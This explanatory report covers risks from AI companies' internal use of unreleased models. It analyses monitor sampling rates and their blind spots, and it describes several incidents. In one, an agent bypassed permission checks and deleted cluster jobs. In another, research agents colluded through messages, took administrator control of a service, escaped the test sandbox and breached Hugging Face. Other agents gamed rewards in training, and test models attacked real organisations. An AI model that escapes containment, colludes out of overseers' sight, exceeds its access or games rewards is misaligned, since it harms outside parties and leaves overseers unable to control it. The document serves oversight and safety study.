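METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, accepts that testing AI models before release can prevent many of the harms that come from malicious customers or mass adoption. Makers of cars, toys and medical devices test them before sale because most of the danger falls on the people who use them. The same timing would suit AI if most of its risk came from malicious customers or mass adoption.

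It then argues that a powerful model can harm outsiders before anyone can buy it. Thieves might steal the weights, or employees might misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons. An AI agent with unintended goals might sabotage research or copy its weights to computers outside the company's control, possibly during training. This was largely a forecast when METR wrote it, and the likelihood of each event is still uncertain. By August 2026, though, OpenAI had acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

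If these harms are possible, the timing of tests matters as much as their quality, because even a perfect test cannot prevent harm that happens before it. Staff had GPT-4 for six months before its release. A test in the last month of such a period would come too late to prevent harm from the first five months of use.

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues predicted that this interval would become more important. They thought the most valuable work for a very capable model might be AI research, because human researchers are scarce and expensive. A company that automated this research could pull further ahead of its rivals, so it might keep its best models to itself, perhaps for as long as it used them. Models kept internal that long would never undergo a review that only a release triggers. This is a prediction about incentives, and companies also have an incentive to release their models because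 they need revenue from customers.

METR and Stix and colleagues also compare AI with other dangerous technologies. METR notes that governments require strong security from people who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology, long before anyone deploys the results. Stix and colleagues reviewed the rules for biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides, and found that they also include risk evaluations and limits on internal access. New chemicals are probably a better comparison for AI models than known pathogens, because a developer often does not know what a model can do until people have used it.

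If all this is right, a company should look for dangerous capabilities before many of its staff start using a model. METR asks for this as a minimum, along with forecasts of what future models will be able to do, internal monitoring, better security for model weights and more disclosure. The review before internal use could concentrate on theft, sabotage and misuse by staff, and leave most of the work on malicious customers for the review before release, since the argument does not show that the two reviews must be identical.

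Stix and colleagues make five recommendations:

1. Test for scheming before internal use, and put controls in place.
2. Give staff different levels of access according to need, possibly with security clearances.
3. Set up a technical team to monitor internal deployment and a board to oversee decisions about it.
4. Give cleared staff and relevant government agencies a description of the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards before internal use begins.
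5. Prepare emergency plans with governments.

Company safety frameworks partly address internal use. Google DeepMind now considers internal use when it assesses models capable of stealth, and Meta promises to send the authorities summaries of internal-use risks where appropriate. Anthropic shares full risk reports with at least 200 employees, but its policy allows it to publish an analysis of an internal model after staff have started using the model.

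### Reasons for lighter internal rules

In October 2024, Anthropic decided that models open to the general public had to withstand intensive attempts to defeat their safeguards. For use by its own employees, whom it can identify, and for safety testing and trusted users, it required access controls and monitoring instead. In May 2025, it also excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its main security standard had to cover. It reasoned that the chemical and biological danger came from large numbers of people using unguarded models, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not change the risk much. In the previous section's formula, staff supply a very small share of the risky requests.

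This reasoning is strongest for misuse by people, and it covers only people the company has vetted, which may not include contractors hired through a vendor. It is much weaker for a model that causes harm on its own. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that internal use starts to matter at High cybersecurity capability because a model inclined to copy its own weights or sabotage research might then succeed, "not because of misuse". Knowing which engineer started an agent gives limited protection if the agent then works unattended. Anthropic recommends that controls eventually bind even the chief executive, which suggests that it does not expect trust in insiders to be enough for the most capable models.

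Another argument for lighter rules is that a company can withdraw an internal model, but this gives little reason to treat internal use differently from release through a public API. METR says that ending either one ends the risks that arise from it. A release that includes the weights is different, because a company cannot recall them. Training is also harder to reverse, because someone could steal the weights for as long as they exist. Some damage from internal use could also outlast a shutdown, for example if an agent had already tampered with the training of its successor.

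Finally, staff have to use a model to learn what it can do. This justifies giving testers access during development, but it doesn't explain why hundreds of other employees need the model at the same time. In the 2025 survey, four companies reported the longest continuous access an outside tester had before release, and their answers ranged from more than two weeks to more than five weeks. If those periods are a fair guide, finishing outside tests first might delay broad internal use by several weeks per model. Tests also miss things that ordinary work reveals, as OpenAI found with the long-running model it had to pause. Expanding access gradually, with monitoring, may therefore work better than a single approval for everyone.

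### How wording moves a use below a threshold

Suppose a company builds a model that gives novices meaningful help with known biological threats but is otherwise no more capable than its predecessors. It gives an unfiltered copy to 300 people in one research division and has no plans to release the model. Under OpenAI's framework, the model would be High in biology and would need safeguards against misuse before deployment, but if "deployment" means release, those safeguards are not yet due. Anthropic's rule on extra analyses of internal models would not apply either, because biological capabilities do not trigger it. The use might also fall outside the Future of Life Institute's definition of broad internal use, since one large division may not amount to "many teams".

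"Deployment" can mean more than public or commercial release. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts, and most of them left room for this broader reading. A company could remove the ambiguity from its own framework by listing the routes that count as deployment.

Words such as "significant" leave room for judgement, and their effect depends on which models the company compares. Suppose a company treats a ten-point rise on a test as significant, and each new model gains four points. Comparing each model with the one before would never trigger a review, while comparing each with the last model reviewed would trigger one at the third new model. Anthropic compares new models with those whose risks it has already analysed in public, which offers some protection against the gradual drift that Vaughan described at NASA. But Anthropic decides for itself what is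 significant, and the 30-day period for an internal model starts only when it has made that decision.

Companies can interpret "new" just as flexibly. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between testing and release, and that it had not mentioned them in the summary it published with the model. Under its framework, it regarded the earlier 3.0 Pro as its last "new" flagship model.

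A company can also change the threshold itself. Anthropic considers AI research automated if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is plausibly responsible for doubling the pace of AI progress. In July 2026 it specified that a large contribution from AI does not meet the second condition if other factors slow progress enough to keep the overall pace constant, reasoning that this balance might continue. The threshold also affects outside review, which a heavily redacted risk report needs only if it covers a model above the threshold or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it.

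OpenAI's newer internal rules depend less on terms such as "deployment". As of August 2026, the company required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its Sol model. An engineer can see whether a training run involves tools without first deciding whether it is a deployment, though somebody still has to judge whether the model is as capable as Sol.

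## Staff use of unreleased models and internal agents

Employees at Anthropic could use Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated the same day, describes it as the company's most capable model, with much higher scores on many benchmarks. During those weeks, staff had a stronger model than Anthropic's customers generally did, and its safe use depended on the checks on internal routes.

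A separate risk assessment of the model shows why those checks mattered. Anthropic had found the model willing to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and earlier versions had, in rare cases, actively hidden what they were doing. Developers often keep changing a model after staff first get access and before release, so employees may have used one of those earlier versions. Anthropic still rated the risk very low, though higher than before. It counted internal monitoring among its protections and hoped to improve the monitoring's coverage.

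### The work and the access it needs

AI companies use unreleased models to write production code (the software a running service depends on), run experiments, prepare training data and analyse safety test results. Anthropic describes a strong incentive to have models replace the skills and judgement of its technical staff as far as possible, because such people are scarce. A reader quotes this passage from the company in a discussion of *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

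Each kind of work gives a model a different way to do damage. An agent that writes production code could leave a weakness in it. An agent that prepares training data could influence how the next model behaves, and one that analyses safety tests could mislead staff about how safe a model is. Anthropic includes all three among the eight routes to catastrophe it considers in the August report. A model could begin most of the eight without breaking into anything, because staff give it the access it needs for its work.

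In May 2026, Anthropic's engineers wrote that giving agents enough access to take down an internal service had become routine. They recommend restricting what each agent can do, since a company can safely deploy an agent that only reads a database far more widely than one that changes live systems. But such restrictions work best for narrow tasks. Someone who asks an agent to find out why an experiment is running slowly doesn't know in advance which files and machines it will need, so the easiest choice is to give it access to all of them.

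Agents can also ask for permission while they work. The same engineers report that users approved about 93% of these requests. That fits the habit of near-automatic approval described earlier and suggests that permission requests are a weak defence against a rare bad action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an automatic mode for when nobody can restrict the agent's surroundings and models have to provide the protection instead.

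Outsiders know little about the limits on internal agents. After Anthropic disclosed security incidents that occurred during its tests, members of Congress asked which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach. A follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office appears to list this among the questions the company did not fully answer.

### A model that stays inside

Anthropic's August report, which covers the period up to 15 July 2026, discusses two models that only its staff use. Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic does not expect many people to use it even internally. Model 2 is slightly more capable than Mythos 5 overall, though worse in some areas. Anthropic has no plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment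 concerns* (2026) reports that staff use it heavily for software, training data and other engineering.

Model 2's lead depends on the measure. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it leads by only 1.5 points on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, which would be about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic left out general skills the model did not need for its purpose. If so, a general benchmark would understate the ability that matters most for internal risk.

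The decision not to release Model 2 does not show that Anthropic considers it dangerous. Mowshowitz suggests several possible reasons, including that the model may be too specialised for customers or that releasing it might speed up rivals. Model 2 fits the prediction by Stix and colleagues that companies might keep some of their best models to themselves. One unconfirmed claim is that Model 2 did not have the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a release, though Anthropic did include it in the August report's analysis of misalignment.

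Part of that analysis relies on experience with other models. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic has not seen severe misalignment across a wide range of situations in its earlier, weaker models, and it considers such misalignment very unlikely in Mythos 5 and Model 2 because it trains newer models in similar ways. This is reasonable evidence, but it would be weaker if Anthropic had trained Model 2 differently to suit internal work. Mowshowitz accepts the conclusion on the assumption that Model 2 resembles the other Claude models in this respect. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an outside review of the report.

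### Adler's argument

Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, had already warned about this kind of use in *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*. Adler points out that companies use their own models to secure the systems those models run on, so a model inclined to deceive its developers could be helping to build the controls on itself. After reviewing what companies had published, Adler concluded that internal use was probably largely unmonitored, despite the importance of the work. Adler asks companies to monitor these interactions for deception and misbehaviour, and thinks outsiders should assume that a company cannot see all the ways its staff use its models until it specifically says otherwise.

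Adler thinks a company's use of its own unfinished AI can harm outsiders, while accepting that in many other industries such use can't. In a discussion with a reader of the original post about cars and aircraft as comparisons, Adler added that an AI company might also lose containment irreversibly. A copy of a model running outside the company's control could go on doing damage, unlike a test aircraft, which does its damage once when it crashes.

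It is still uncertain how likely current models are to attempt anything like this. But deception is not the only reason to monitor them. According to the same discussion, AI systems asked to improve code have removed essential features, so they could also remove a security check by accident. A monitor that reads the changes might catch the removal whether or not it was deliberate.

Adler's rule about silent companies is more debatable. A company may monitor its staff's agents but keep the details private, because describing a monitor's weaknesses would help anyone trying to avoid it, including a model later trained on the description. Silence is only weak evidence that a company is not monitoring. But it gives outsiders no reason to believe that monitoring exists, and assuming that it does would reward companies for publishing nothing.

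### How much of the activity Anthropic checks

Companies have since disclosed enough to test part of Adler's claim. For example, OpenAI disclosed figures on its coding agents and later admitted gaps. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic test their offline monitors on invented transcripts that contain harmful actions. In February, Anthropic also listed security monitoring and checks on pull requests (proposed changes to shared code).

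Anthropic's August report gives separate figures for different kinds of internal traffic. The table follows the account by ai.rud.is. "Extended reasoning" means the model works through a problem at length before it answers.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share that it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with extended reasoning from common agent tools | The answer | All |
| Answers with extended reasoning that show signs of tool use | The answer | 5% |
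| Consequential actions by common coding agents | The request and the answer | 25% |
| Other traffic through the internal API that shows signs of tool use | The request and the answer | 0.2% |
| Everything else | The request and the answer | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The third row understates the monitor's coverage, because each request normally includes earlier parts of the session. About half of the text from common agent tools passes through this monitor at some point. A further automated stage removes false alarms and leaves about 50 sessions a week for Anthropic's researchers to read. Checking five times as much traffic of the same kind would raise that to roughly 250, unless the company also made the filter stricter, which could discard real warnings.

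Anthropic's argument that internal misuse by a model would not lead to catastrophe depends partly on this coverage. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a model that took harmful actions would probably try several times, and many of those attempts would occur where Anthropic monitors, so the company would probably detect at least one and be able to respond. This part of the argument concerns harms that Anthropic could still reverse, and it excludes a model that quietly puts less effort into its work.

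The second and third steps are much stronger for some traffic than for other traffic. Suppose a monitor reads a random share *q* of a model's actions and recognises every harmful action that it reads. The chance that it catches at least one of *n* harmful actions is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* at 25%, the monitor would catch at least one of ten harmful actions 94% of the time. With *q* at 0.2%, it would do so only 2% of the time, and the model would have to take about 350 harmful actions before the monitor had an even chance of catching one. Real monitors also miss some harmful actions in what they read, which lowers the chance of detection. However, each request includes earlier material, so one sampled action can reveal several others, which raises that chance.

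The calculation assumes that the harmful actions occur on a route that the monitor samples. If they all occur where *q* is zero, the monitor will miss them however many there are. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" all occurred on traffic sampled at 0.2%. Mowshowitz objects to the argument for a different reason. He doubts that dangerous misbehaviour would stand out from the milder kinds that Anthropic already detects and tolerates.

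Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring does not cover all agent use and that people could disable it fairly easily. It describes the specific weaknesses only in the unredacted report, to keep them out of search engines and training data. A METR employee who spent three weeks testing the system found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. After the test incidents, Anthropic extended offline monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use.

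Adler's description of internal use as largely unmonitored therefore no longer fits the common coding tools at either company, though it still fit much of Anthropic's other internal traffic when the company published these rates. The advice to assume that a company does not see all of its internal use has held up better, since both companies later found activity they had missed.

### The agents that deleted the jobs

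An incident in the August report shows what can happen when AI use is neither logged nor monitored. According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company did not log this employee's AI use or cover it with its automated offline monitoring. The agent started several sub-agents to share the work, and they were not monitored either. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, it started them without the usual permission checks. One of them then deleted a large number of computing jobs that people had submitted to the cluster.

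Anthropic found out because of the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it cannot confirm this without a record of what the agent did.

The old instructions were an inherited default like those described earlier, perhaps written for a weaker model or a less sensitive system. The missing record is harder to classify. Somebody may have deliberately exempted the employee from logging, perhaps without expecting the exemption to extend to a group of agents with no permission checks, or the gap may have gone unnoticed. In either case, the two weaknesses were worse together, because the agents could act without approval and nobody could reconstruct what they had done.

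Offline monitoring would probably have come too late to save the jobs. It could have shown what the agent was trying to do, and it might have revealed earlier sessions in which the same instructions had switched off the checks without visible harm. Limiting permissions would have been more useful for preventing the damage, because the agent could not have harmed anyone else's work if the cluster had let each agent delete only the jobs it had started. Anthropic now has controls that would very likely have stopped the agent from bypassing the permission checks.

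If Anthropic's explanation is right, the incident falls outside the main risk that its misalignment analysis measures. Mowshowitz notes that the analysis concerns intentional harm and explicitly excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. An accident can still make deliberate harm possible. Mowshowitz cites Nate Soares, a researcher who has long warned about advanced AI, who points out that a model could carelessly start sub-agents that turn out to be misaligned, even if the first model was not. Anthropic's distinction is useful for analysing what a model is trying to do, but nobody can apply it with much confidence on a route without records.

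A single incident cannot show how often agents run in this way, and how this one was discovered suggests that other cases have gone unnoticed. People notice when many jobs disappear, but they might never notice an agent that read a confidential file or altered one line in a training dataset. Without monitoring, people are most likely to discover the actions that disrupt somebody's work, which are not necessarily the most dangerous. Anthropic's offline monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use on sensitive clusters.

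### The 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced a trial rule restricting one kind of internal use. The company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which aims to make AI models more capable (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic adopted the rule voluntarily, along with a delay of at least six weeks in the main training of its next model.

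The rule addresses the danger that a developer could use a new model that is good at AI research to build a stronger one before anyone understands the first one well. A wait gives staff some time to look for problems before the model contributes to its successor. Model 2's results suggest why this matters, since its lead over Mythos 5 was much larger at substituting for researchers than on the general index.

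The rule leaves many uses unrestricted. A restriction on capabilities research alone would allow safety research, security work, testing and ordinary product engineering from the first day. Staff can also continue to do capabilities research with older models. A fixed wait doesn't require the new model to pass any tests, so it ends on the fifteenth day whether or not the tests have gone well, although Anthropic could still extend a particular wait if it found something worrying.

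Someone also has to decide what counts as capabilities research. If an engineer asks a new model to fix a slow program that loads training data, the task is routine software maintenance, but it would speed up the development of the next model. Safety research can be just as hard to classify, because a method for making a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful. A narrow definition of capabilities research would let much of the work the rule is meant to delay go ahead immediately.

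Fourteen days is short compared with past practice. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for three times that long before its announcement, and even the shortest outside testing period mentioned earlier, from the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, was longer.

The value of the wait also depends on how staff use the model in the meantime. Suppose a problem appears at random times, on average once in 30 days of normal staff use. Fourteen days of normal use would have about a 37% chance of revealing it, but if staff used the model only a tenth as much, the chance would be under 5%. Using the model widely for other work would therefore produce more evidence, but it would also expose more of the company's systems before that evidence was available. Mowshowitz considers pilot use inside a company valuable if the company monitors it properly. Limiting use to a small group with complete logging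 and narrow permissions would be a sensible compromise, though it would take longer to find rare problems.

None of this would have done much to prevent the job deletions. The rule could have delayed that agent only if the agent was running on a new model and doing capabilities research. Even then, the old instructions would still have been there on the fifteenth day. A company needs access rules as well as timing rules because they solve different problems.

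Outsiders would also struggle to check whether Anthropic observes the wait, because it applies only to internal use. One of Amodei's proposals for legislation could help. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists it as embedded evaluators with "employee-like access". These evaluators could see when staff first used a model and for what, provided their access extended to the teams and clusters where the company's own monitoring is weakest.

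## Test and training environments that run without production safeguards

Developers usually test a model's dangerous capabilities without production safeguards because blocked responses would hide what the model can do. OpenAI leaves its classifiers out of cybersecurity tests for this reason and uses the results to decide which safeguards a release needs.

The tests also push models harder than most customers do. OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, to find the limit of its models' abilities. One test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must find a flaw in software and exploit it. Of these, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may be impossible. An agent that keeps working on a task it can't solve has plenty of time to try things outside the task.

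Training runs also often lack production safeguards. Developers can't just copy a product's filter into training, because training rewards whatever gets a task done and the model might learn to get past the filter. When Anthropic built a classifier for its training environments, it adapted the design to avoid teaching the model to evade the classifier.

Developers rely on isolation, network limits and monitoring in place of the missing safeguards. A test normally runs in a *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment that should contain any damage the model does. Network limits control what the sandbox can connect to, and monitoring should reveal when either of them fails. Apart from the model's own training, these controls may be the only barrier between a dangerous action and the outside world, so they have to be stronger than they would need to be in a product.

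Test and training environments are rarely completely isolated. Some of OpenAI's tasks required web pages or extra software, which the company supplied through shared internal services, and some tasks had stricter rules than others. A weakness in one shared service could therefore affect many runs. If isolation fails in one run in 10,000, a developer should expect about ten escapes in 100,000 runs. A live monitor that stops nine in ten escapes would reduce that to about one, but only if a model capable of escaping can't also interfere with the monitor.

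### OpenAI's decisions from May to July 2026

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. Most of the agents running on these models were supposed to work separately, and many were supposed to work offline. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages with other agents and saw several cases of forbidden internet access, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

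OpenAI continued the training, so the model mainly responsible for the later breach trained while agents could reach one another and the internet. OpenAI found afterwards that training had reinforced some of this behaviour. Anthropic had made a different choice in February, when it noticed Mythos Preview gaming its rewards and discarded three days of training. That decision was probably easier, because the people who run training already look for gamed rewards, but may see agents sending messages and going online as a problem for the security team.

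On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI's later investigation found that agents had taken administrator control of the service the day before the alert.

The activity continued for another week, until it overloaded the service and caused an outage late on 4 July. Another alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders discovered that agents had administrator control. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the known weaknesses and rebuilt the service. OpenAI also reported the flaw to the software's supplier. But the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the agents' messages or understand their significance,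 although another team had seen such messages in May. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, again with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have.

By 8 July, agents had internet access again. Over the next few days, models escaped the test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They took four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

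Booth (2026) recounts in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's security tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the more than five and a half hours between, agents gained deeper access to OpenAI's own research systems. On 20 July, the two companies compared findings and realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, nearly eight weeks after its staff had first seen agents break the rules.

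### Why the early signs did not stop the tests

Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes that the company both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. Both are true, but of different people. The team in May saw the behaviour, and the on-call staff in June investigated it and let it continue. Only the leaders of the July response lacked an important fact that colleagues already had. In the terms used earlier for missing checks, the gap was unnoticed by the people with the power to close it, though others in the company had noticed it.

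OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response, but it has not explained why the on-call staff thought the run could continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company's technical report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. That reasoning matters because the possible explanations call for different remedies. The staff may have lacked the authority to stop an important test, or thought that the agents were still contained. They may also have seen nothing strange in the alert, since agents in a hacking test are expected to hack. In that case, a more sensitive alarm would have helped little, and the staff would have needed a clear rule about which attacks were part of the test.

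The July response had a similar weakness, because it repaired the service without changing the conditions that had led agents to attack it. The same research model went back to the same kind of test, which still contained tasks that no model had solved. Those tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Removing them, or giving agents an acceptable way to report that a task seemed impossible, might have reduced the pressure to look elsewhere. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* reports that after the breach, the company at first understood the incident mainly as a security problem, and only later as a problem with the models' behaviour.

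### Research controls and production controls

OpenAI compared the protections in its tests with those it uses elsewhere and tried several of them after the incident. The table gives the results.

| Safeguard | Where OpenAI normally used it | In the July tests | What OpenAI found afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking classifiers for cyberattacks | Standard customer products | Off | They would have flagged the high-risk activity |
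| Standing instructions and the product's surrounding software | Customer products | Simpler, generic instructions | Attacks on out-of-scope systems could fall to under 1% of the baseline rate |
| A second model that reviews risky actions before they run | An optional mode of Codex, its coding agent | Absent | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested |
| Monitoring of models' written reasoning | Mainly staff coding | Not focused on research runs | The newer version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach |

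As the last row shows, OpenAI could monitor nearly all of its staff's coding and still miss its most dangerous activity, because an ExploitGym run did not count as staff coding.

These findings support OpenAI's view that its customers' products were much safer than its tests, but they are weaker evidence that the same safeguards would have prevented the breach. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so a classifier designed to block attacks would flag an agent doing its assigned task as well as one attacking Hugging Face. Turning the classifier on might have prevented the breach, but it would also have made the test useless.

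The figure of under 1% comes from preliminary experiments with a test that OpenAI designed after the incident. OpenAI's report attributes the improvement to the Codex setup in one passage and to the ChatGPT setup in another, so it isn't entirely clear which product the figure describes. The figure is also relative to a baseline. If 700 agents joined an attack at the baseline rate, 1% of that would still be seven, and seven might be enough when one agent's discovery can help all the others. But agents in this incident drew one another into the attack, so a group of seven might never have formed. A test of agents working separately could miss these interactions and so overestimate or underestimate the remaining risk.

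The timing alone makes the claim about monitoring plausible. Agents started exchanging messages again on 8 July and first obtained confidential information from Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, so a monitor could have detected the activity more than two days earlier. However, OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour, so catching the same incident afterwards is a fairly easy test. The result also doesn't show how many false alarms the monitor would raise in thousands of harmless runs, and staff who receive too many may start to dismiss them.

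OpenAI received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, but let the run continue. Another alert would have helped only if the people who received it had acted on it, which is presumably why OpenAI now expects staff to pause a run if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

### What models learn in training

A test without safeguards can reveal bad behaviour, but a training run can also strengthen it. OpenAI found that cheating increased during training of the model behind the breach. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI tries to fix faulty tasks, but it trains on so many that it struggles to ensure each has a legitimate solution.

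To see how much such faults matter, Anthropic researchers trained a large model on 80 real training environments that had either already let a model cheat or had a weakness that would allow it. They then tested the model in simulated scenarios, some of which drew on that summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside systems. The same model without the extra training did not misbehave as much, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

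This experiment is good evidence that cheating in training can lead to more serious misbehaviour, because the comparison isolates the effect of the extra training. It gives little idea of how often this happens, because Anthropic deliberately concentrated faulty environments that would normally form a small part of the training mixture, and another AI model simulated the results of every action. Anthropic suspects that its remaining faulty environments contributed to its own incidents, but does not think they were the only cause.

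Training can also weaken the monitoring meant to catch such behaviour. In the spring, Anthropic found that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally used a model's written reasoning as training material. The company tries hard to avoid this because it might teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Monitors that read the reasoning would then be less useful wherever staff or customers use the model.

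### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and identified three incidents the next day. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. The earliest cases dated from April.

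All three incidents involved tests built by Irregular, an outside company that designs security tests for AI models. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the machines were connected to the internet without either company knowing, so the models could reach it without bypassing any isolation.

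In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and the model took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic intentionally ran the models without classifiers or product monitoring, but they did have their usual safety training.

Either company could have found the mistake by checking the connection before the tests began. Live monitoring could also have caught it during the runs, which each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by the time of its announcement, and neither had detected the intrusion. Anthropic might not have investigated without OpenAI's disclosure.

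Anthropic later admitted that its major security effort that spring had missed evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all". It had monitored some high-risk tests live, but for most it had only run automated reviews on a sample of the records afterwards. Sampling works poorly for incidents this rare. The six runs were about one in every 23,500. A random 10% sample would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of them, and a 1% sample only a 6% chance. Even if the sample included one, the reviewer would still have had to recognise the problem.

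The July review was incomplete because the AI agent Anthropic used to search for runs that might have had internet access missed a set of them. In August, while collecting records for METR, staff found the missing set. It contained a fourth incident, which dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. An initial scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to examine, and Claude identified only the same four incidents as serious. The wider search makes a fifth serious case in those records less likely, though it relied on one of Anthropic's own models to recognise misconduct by its other models.

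### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, because the models had apparently believed that the real systems were part of the exercise. That interpretation relied heavily on the models' written reasoning. By September, the company thought the models had pursued the task recklessly and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It regretted making such strong claims about what the models believed.

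The change came partly from *resampling*, in which researchers restart a model from a point in its record to see what it does, sometimes after altering the evidence. Stronger evidence that the systems were real had little effect on Mythos 5's actions until that evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had counted it as encouraging that another model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. When researchers restarted that model, it usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

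Results from a simulated version of one of the tests weaken the case for relying on a model's own judgement when isolation fails. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, misbehaved about 30% of the time. Those models always described the environment as simulated before acting, correctly in this version, so the rates may not apply to real systems. Even 30% would be far too high if a test had an open connection and no other protection.

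Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The classifiers for Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three main incidents, and Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two. A new offline monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considers the most worrying, because the model's repeated claims that everything was simulated misled the monitor too.

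That failure is relevant to OpenAI's claim about its newer monitor, which also examines reasoning as well as actions. Such a monitor could catch one incident and still miss another in which the model gives innocent-sounding reasons. A fairer test would use cases that the monitor's builders had not studied. OpenAI could run its monitor on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic has published.

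### The UK AI Security Institute's test

Days after OpenAI's disclosure, a similar problem occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity test using seven models. In ten of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

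In this case, AISI deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyberattack classifiers. It had judged this an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. This resembles the old exemptions that people carry forward to new uses, except that AISI carried its decision forward to more capable models in much the same test.

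AISI responded much faster than OpenAI had, ending all the runs and isolating the machines within an hour of the alert on 28 July. But the alert came up to three days after the misconduct began, when general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. AISI had no monitor designed to follow the test while it ran, and by the time it stopped the agents, they had already sent messages to strangers.

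### What outside reviewers have checked

Wijk and two colleagues wrote the main independent review of the OpenAI incident. Two of the three work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 agent records, including the models' raw reasoning. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the text.

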